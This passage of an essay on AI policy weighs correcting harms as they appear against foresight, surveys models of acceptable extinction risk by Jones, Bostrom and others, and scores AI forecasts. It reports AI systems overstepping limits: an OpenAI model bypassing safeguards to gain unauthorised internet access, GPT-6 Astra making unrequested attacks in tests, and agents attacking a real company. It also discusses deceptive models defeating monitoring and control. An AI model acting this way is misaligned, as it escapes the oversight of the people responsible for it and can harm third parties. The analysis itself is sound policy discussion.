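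Croy's main objection is that the country can't know whether the chance is that high without the kind of prediction Collingridge ruled out. Nobody can spend everything on finding and correcting errors, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how bad the errors will be. Croy also thinks a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He would keep some easily corrected options among those under development and use the limited predictions that are often possible. This amendment is sensible, but it means correction can't entirely replace foresight.

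In *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead for AI's effects. This is near enough to extrapolate from current research, and perhaps far enough away that people can still change course. But at the pace of AI development in 2026, even five years may be too far ahead to see clearly.

By Collingridge's standards, AI is flexible in some ways and rigid in others. A company can, within hours, withdraw or replace a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight one. The most capable models also need enormous, specialised data centres, whose owners will want to keep them in use. And a firm that has dismissed its translators can't easily go back to human translation.

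### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for correcting AI's harms as they appear. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout, and think institutions will have time to adapt.

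Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes: researchers invent new methods, such as large language models; companies turn these into products; individuals and firms decide to adopt them; and the products spread through society, which may require new laws or reorganised workplaces. A better model directly speeds up only the first. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

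Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness.

Self-driving cars are the best evidence in the essay that correction works. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in the field. Its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media did not follow this pattern. Investigators can usually find out why a car hit someone, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds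 have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but they can't correct a harm until someone has traced it to its cause.

### How fast people are adopting AI

In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 percent of firms said they used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 percent in early 2031. But adoption rarely rises at a constant rate, and the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much of their work AI does.

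Many people can use a technology without using it much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive.

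In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor added evidence in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors used AI in some way, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

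These figures predate the agents of 2026, and the guide includes a reason not to extrapolate from them. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose a model for each question. When people are slow to change their habits, a company can sometimes change the product so that they don't have to.

Capability has grown much faster than adoption. The number of firms using AI rose by about a fifth in eight months. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete would have more than tripled in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor would not regard this as a refutation, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis.

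But the growing gap does make it harder to learn from experience. A hospital that studies one model for three years may be ready to adopt AI only when that model is obsolete. Its lessons about staffing and record-keeping will probably still apply, but its knowledge of the model's typical mistakes may not. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

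### Harms that don't wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been fairly ordinary. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks new dangers unknown even to AI's developers could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

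Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of adopting AI that organisations do, so they rely on resilience, the strategy Wildavsky preferred, to deal with misuse. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Buterin would also favour many of them, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more reluctant than he is to restrict the models themselves.

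Supporters of correcting harms as they appear argue that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up. To delay it longer, governments would need ever wider powers over what people may publish and build. If a cheaper way to train models then made the controls ineffective, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

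Supporters of this approach cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Software makers responded with better testing and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automated tools have also found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and they came to be used mainly for defense.

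This record supports resilience against attacks that leave most of society intact. It is much less reassuring about an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone had learned from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government has invested too little in resilience, which they blame partly on a political system with too many ways to block action. That underinvestment makes it hard to trust that institutions will use the time they have to adapt.

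### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear of losing control of AI by distinguishing what a system can do from its power to change the world. A model may be able to run a company, but it has no power over one until somebody gives it access to accounts and the authority to make decisions. People can limit that access to what each task requires, monitor what the system does, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can guarantee the system has good goals.

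They also argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take orders too literally.

Correcting harms as they appear works less well against deception, because a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call it an engineering problem, which developers can address by looking inside a model and using other AI systems to monitor it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that such control is not enough without alignment.

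Events in 2026 also complicate the distinction between capability and power. The OpenAI model that bypassed its safeguards gained internet access that nobody had authorised, so a capable system can sometimes obtain power without being given it. The model was also internal, and a developer can start using a new system the day training ends, even if customers take years to adopt it. An army that fears its rivals may adopt one nearly as quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

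Wildavsky's critics pointed out that trial and error offers no protection against a mistake that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero and that research may settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers first gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 and later ruled out. But the astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive and could keep measuring until then, whereas nobody knows how long researchers have to settle the question about AI.

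### Signs that correction is failing

Since Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat new capabilities as evidence against their view, a fair test has to look at what people do with AI. They suggest watching how fast people adopt it. If, within a couple of years, many hospitals let AI treat patients without a doctor's approval while regulators were still studying earlier models, institutions would not have the time that their argument relies on. The same would be true if AI use rose from a few percent of working hours to a third over that period. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

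They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence that AI was much better than skilled fraudsters at talking people out of their savings would count heavily against the second prediction. An experiment in which AI raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give willingly.

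Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but this falls short of repeated self-improvement because people still direct the work. If the speed-up kept growing as people did less, the case for waiting to see what harms appear would be much weaker.

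Supporters' account of how organisations come to trust AI depends on faults showing up in minor work first. Investigators could check this after each serious accident by looking for the same fault in the system's earlier, less important work. If they usually found it, companies could prevent later accidents by watching more closely. If they repeatedly found that systems had clean records until they gained real authority, a good record would no longer be a reason to trust the next system.

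## How much danger the benefits could justify

Two people can agree on everything AI is likely to do and still disagree about whether to build it, because one would accept a larger risk for the same benefits. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a risk is acceptable. Their answers range from almost none to 97 percent, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

### When to switch the AI off

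In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries some chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it and, if humanity survives, keeps the level of income it has reached.

Jones compares money with lives using the value of a year of life, which is about $250,000 for an average American. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. At an annual risk of 1 percent, the expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is therefore worth about 6 percent of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10 percent, so society should keep going. But people value their lives more as they get richer, so the loss grows. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss equals the gain, and society should stop. The general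 rule is to stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure by a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, or "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, reaching ten only after consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

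At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing only from 6 to 7 in Jones's units. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the chance of extinction has reached 4 percent. At a risk aversion of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the chance of extinction has reached 2 percent.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop at once in all three cases, because the first year would cost 12 percent of consumption and gain only 10 percent. With log utility, that one-point increase reduces the time society should use AI from 40 years to none. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within one percentage point.

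People also differ widely from the average. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. Even at an annual risk of 2 percent, Jones's formula implies that this person should want to run the AI for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also models a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. At a risk aversion of 2, society should accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction. Even if AI brought infinite wealth straight away, the limit would be only 7.1 percent, because wellbeing could rise only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway.

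The limit rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Jones adds up wellbeing over the future, giving later years less weight. Without AI the total is 325. Faster growth raises it to 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Halving the death rate as well raises the total to 458, and 1 − 325/458 is 29 percent. Extra money soon adds little because wellbeing has a ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth nearly as much as any other year. Extinction also takes away years of life, so Jones describes the gain and the loss as "in the same units".

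Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, which is a lot to expect. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the limit would be about 10 percent. Jones also assumes that the death rate never falls without the dangerous AI. If specialised medical tools could halve it safely, the dangerous AI would add little except wealth, and the limit would drop back to about 4 percent. A large gamble therefore makes sense in this model only if there is no safer way to get the cures.

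Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. The models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction would be much worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than the models justify.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output as people cut back their activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think AI is more dangerous than Covid-19. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential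 risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income annually to avoid it could be justified, provided the money removed the risk.

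Some of the money would probably be wasted, so Jones's main example is less optimistic. The risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best amount averaged above 8 percent. Most cases justified at least 1 percent, or about $850 a year for each American, but the best amount could be nothing where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

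Nobody has yet measured the effect of safety research, so the exact percentages mean little. According to Gilson (2026), Jones doesn't claim to know the right number. But the conclusion that society should spend a good deal is fairly secure, because even pessimistic assumptions about the research usually support it.

Jones reaches this conclusion without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should reason the same way. They say a democratic government can't base its policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that reasoning implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, they argue, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

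### Bostrom's 97 percent

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery relies almost entirely on years of life. He assumes that people alive today have a remaining life expectancy of about 40 years. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which would raise that expectancy to 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, the expectancy becomes (1 − x) × 1,400. This exceeds 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

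The result depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, even with the cure.

A launch can be delayed, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year during the wait and lose their chance of a very long life. If research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a tenth each year, then once that chance has fallen to about 19 percent, another year would lower it by roughly 2 percentage points. But the 2.5 percent of people who died in that year would each lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life, an average loss of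 about 2 percentage points across the population. Waiting any longer would lose more than it gained.

The best delay is (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
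|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Long delays make sense only if safety research moves at an intermediate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 11.3 years, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life much more than the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But people who discount the future also want a better life sooner. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the delay would shrink to 6.7 years, and if the improvement were large enough, a higher discount rate would favour launching earlier.

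### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system and before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the system directly and use it to help with their work, whereas earlier they could only study weaker systems and guess at the design of the dangerous one. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

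Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier work is worthwhile so that the productive period begins sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should end early if the system keeps passing its tests and last longer if it keeps failing them.

Both the burst of safety progress and the idea that the danger begins at launch are assumptions. The OpenAI model that gained unauthorised internet access in 2026 was still internal. If a system can cause a catastrophe while researchers are testing it, building it sooner brings the danger sooner. A late pause also requires a company to hold back a finished, very valuable product while its competitors catch up.

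Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Some countries might cheat, or exempt their military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A pause meant to be temporary could also become permanent. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, but he describes current leads as a few months.

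The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left would do best with a wait of almost 13 years, when the risk is about 13 percent. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off would usually shorten the delay.

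### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis, which counts only existing people, doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as just the result of a calculation. The complaint is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold. But Bostrom does offer "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, and readers may well treat it as advice.

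Häggström also objects that the calculation measures wellbeing and largely ignores people's other preferences, such as their concern for future generations. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but only those already alive, and he thinks the old caring about the young and the young caring about the old roughly cancel out.

Even moderate concern for later generations makes the best delay considerably longer. Suppose that people value humanity's survival after them as much as their own 1,400 years of life, and that waiting creates no other danger of extinction. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 8 percent.

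Counting every possible future person equally has a far greater effect. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If humanity would otherwise have had 10^16 descendants, one of Bostrom's earlier and more conservative estimates, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers. He also considers it an impractical detour to bring future generations into arguments about AI, because he thinks AI could soon kill people alive now.

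Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's single gamble, with infinite wealth and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations live longer too. But this increase assumes that if people decline the gamble, their descendants will never find another way to halve the death rate, which is hard to believe over a very long future.

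Bostrom's average also doesn't show how deaths and extra years are distributed. If a launch were certain to kill 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but almost nobody would call this an improvement. Using an average is more reasonable when everyone faces the same odds, but even then it doesn't account for the possible end of humanity.

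### Whether going faster can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed of development gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Their model assumes that the world is already dangerous and that the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. If technology will eventually make the world safe, faster development shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages before it is safe, with hazards of 0.2, 1 and 0.2 percent a year. If each stage lasts 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.28 and the chance of catastrophe is 24 percent. Moving twice as fast halves the cumulative hazard to 0.14 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 13 percent. If people stopped at the first stage because it seemed fairly safe, they would accumulate the same 0.28 after 140 years, and the total would keep growing. If technology never makes the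 world safe, a temporary burst of speed neither prevents the eventual catastrophe nor makes it more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that risk may rise while a society is poor and eager for new technology, then fall as it grows rich and can afford more protection. The prospect of growth can also help, because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now.

These results assume that all the technologies affecting risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures keep improving at their old pace, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI could easily cause this kind of imbalance, because companies can start releasing models twice as fast without a matching speedup in how governments write laws or hospitals repair their software.

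Transition risk can reverse the argument for speed because it comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Suppose reaching safety takes ten dangerous experiments. If running one a year creates a yearly hazard of 0.01, the total over ten years is 0.10. If running two a year creates a yearly hazard of 0.02, the work takes five years and the total is still 0.10. But if hurrying makes each experiment riskier, so that running two a year creates a yearly hazard of 0.04, the total doubles to 0.20. In general, speed increases transition risk when doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly hazard.

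Existing dangers still make it risky to go too slowly. If the example also includes a state hazard of 0.01 a year, the total hazard at one experiment a year is 0.20. At two a year, the transition hazard is 0.20 and the state hazard is 0.05, for a total of 0.25. At one every two years, extra care reduces the transition hazard to 0.05, but the state hazard accumulates over 20 years to 0.20, again totaling 0.25. The safest pace is somewhere between these last two. The December 2025 version of the paper, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), concludes that this pace may be limited but is always above zero if there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that it "may easily be high".

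AI is probably one of the cases where haste is dangerous, since a company that trains new models twice as often has half as long to test each one. That is a reason to slow down, but it is a reason to stop permanently only if the world without further AI would be extremely safe. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 version, suggested that it might be, because if growth stopped for a thousand years, nobody would be inventing new dangers and the hazard could fall almost to zero. This may be right about research accidents, but existing weapons would remain.

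According to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the paper's 2020 version treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. In practice, a country or company that funds safety bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Growth could therefore make everyone richer without leading to the safety spending that the model predicts.

### Facts and values

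Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could in principle learn how fast safety work reduces the danger, whether AI would greatly extend people's lives, and whether safer tools could do the same. They may also get better estimates of the chance of catastrophe with and without AI. Other disagreements are moral. No experiment can determine how much people not yet born should count, whether a distant year matters as much as next year, or whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves.

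How much risk aversion to assume is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Economists can observe how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but they can infer little from this about how people would value a 55-fold rise in income. It is a moral choice whether to use the risk aversion of the average person, the most cautious or the poorest.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom largely about facts. If extinction were as close to certain as they think, Bostrom's own calculation would also count against launching now. Häggström disagrees with Bostrom mainly on moral grounds. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, which could still fall below Bostrom's limit, but he doesn't accept that longer lives for existing people could justify that risk.

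Values also determine which facts matter most. Someone who counts only the lifespans of living people most needs to know whether AI would cure ageing within those people's lifetimes. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive needs to know how much a delay would reduce the total risk, because humanity could still find the cures later if it survives.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. AI companies may be risking far more lives, for far greater benefits, and unlike the driver, they haven't asked the people who would die.

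The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. His own is 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, because 0.98^35 is about 0.49. Any such limit would therefore have to apply to the total risk from all developers over a period.

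A patient can refuse an operation. If everyone on Earth had the same right to refuse superintelligence, one person could block it, and the same rule would have blocked most large projects. But if a majority can decide, the minority can't opt out. Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't work at this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025, he thought neither condition was met. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

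Democratic consent is a reasonable minimum, but a vote in one country can't authorise a risk to everyone else. A company's customers can't authorise it either, since they have agreed only to use a product. Refusing the risk also affects people who never agreed to the refusal, including some who will die before a safer system is ready. Still, voters can reverse a refusal later, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to wait while safety research is making progress, but a weaker one if the research stalls and people keep dying.

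## Whether harms can be foreseen in time

Voters and governments can weigh a danger only if someone identifies it while they can still act. Collingridge thought this rarely happens with new technology. Researchers have been trying to foresee AI's effects for at least a decade, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasts of when AI will learn to attack computers, who will be harmed, and how governments will respond need separate scores, because a forecaster may be right about one and wrong about another.

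### Methods of foresight

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that legislators could learn about a technology's likely effects before they voted on it. Its staff consulted scientists, companies and affected groups, often for 18 months or more, and then published a report comparing several policies without recommending one. In 1993, the office estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released near Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but it did not estimate how likely such an attack was.

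Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after it had produced about 750 reports. Its careful pace would be too slow for AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, that length grows about 14-fold in 18 months.

Scenario exercises are quicker. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the quantity and the wind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar exercises for AI. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurers working independently would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. An event expected once in 50 years, with an average loss of $100 billion, would have an expected loss of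 $2 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want the stories because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors may not know how likely liver damage is, but they know what it looks like. Writing stories can add harms to the list, though the insurers would still have no accident records to base their probabilities on. A vivid story can also make a harm seem more likely than it is, which is a good reason to have someone other than the writer estimate the probability.

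Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) predicted what would happen to society if AI progress sped up in various ways. Such predictions help a government plan for an event without knowing whether it will happen.

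Elicitation can also show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. Those worried about AI put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

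*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose early-warning signs, called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts first list the milestones that AI would have to pass before some major event, then draw an arrow from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if something important can't be reached without it.

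Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to map the milestones leading to AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. One of the three "canaries", or early warning signs, they identified was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They drew the arrows between milestones themselves and had not tested the method in practice. Flexible memory would also be a poor warning sign, because researchers could argue for years about whether a model had it.

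A warning sign that testers can measure would work better. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. This is a clear warning, but AISI reported it two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company.

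Canaries also work only if people already know which event they fear and some time passes between the sign and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that a good map of milestones could show developers what to build next.

### Dates and capabilities

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent.

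The same people overestimated carbon removal, expecting machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they were. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did no better than someone who assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it was still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

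The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would indicate whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust, but it found almost no relation between the two. The record therefore can't show whether the worried group's 20 percent or the sceptics' 0.12 percent is closer to the truth.

Some forecasters learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

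A newer panel made the same kind of error. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

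The test's problems change over time, so later models may score lower on a new set. The set was also small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that it contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and other models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so it was only three problems too low.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

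| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
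| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The mathematics forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 percent around the time of the survey. Among the tests of ability, forecasters made their largest error on cybersecurity, where early warning would have been especially useful.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual and predicted pace of change for 15 quantities and finds that AI moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. This figure averages the results by category, because seven of the 15 quantities concerned computing power. Averaging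 all 15 individually gives 75 percent, which the group considers a worse guide. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the advance to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The group graded its own predictions, but it published each one, so others can check them. One of the least accurate was for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. Faulty test problems may partly explain the gap. OpenAI later examined 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole test.

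Forecasts made in 2026 have also become outdated quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reports that its author's mid-January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

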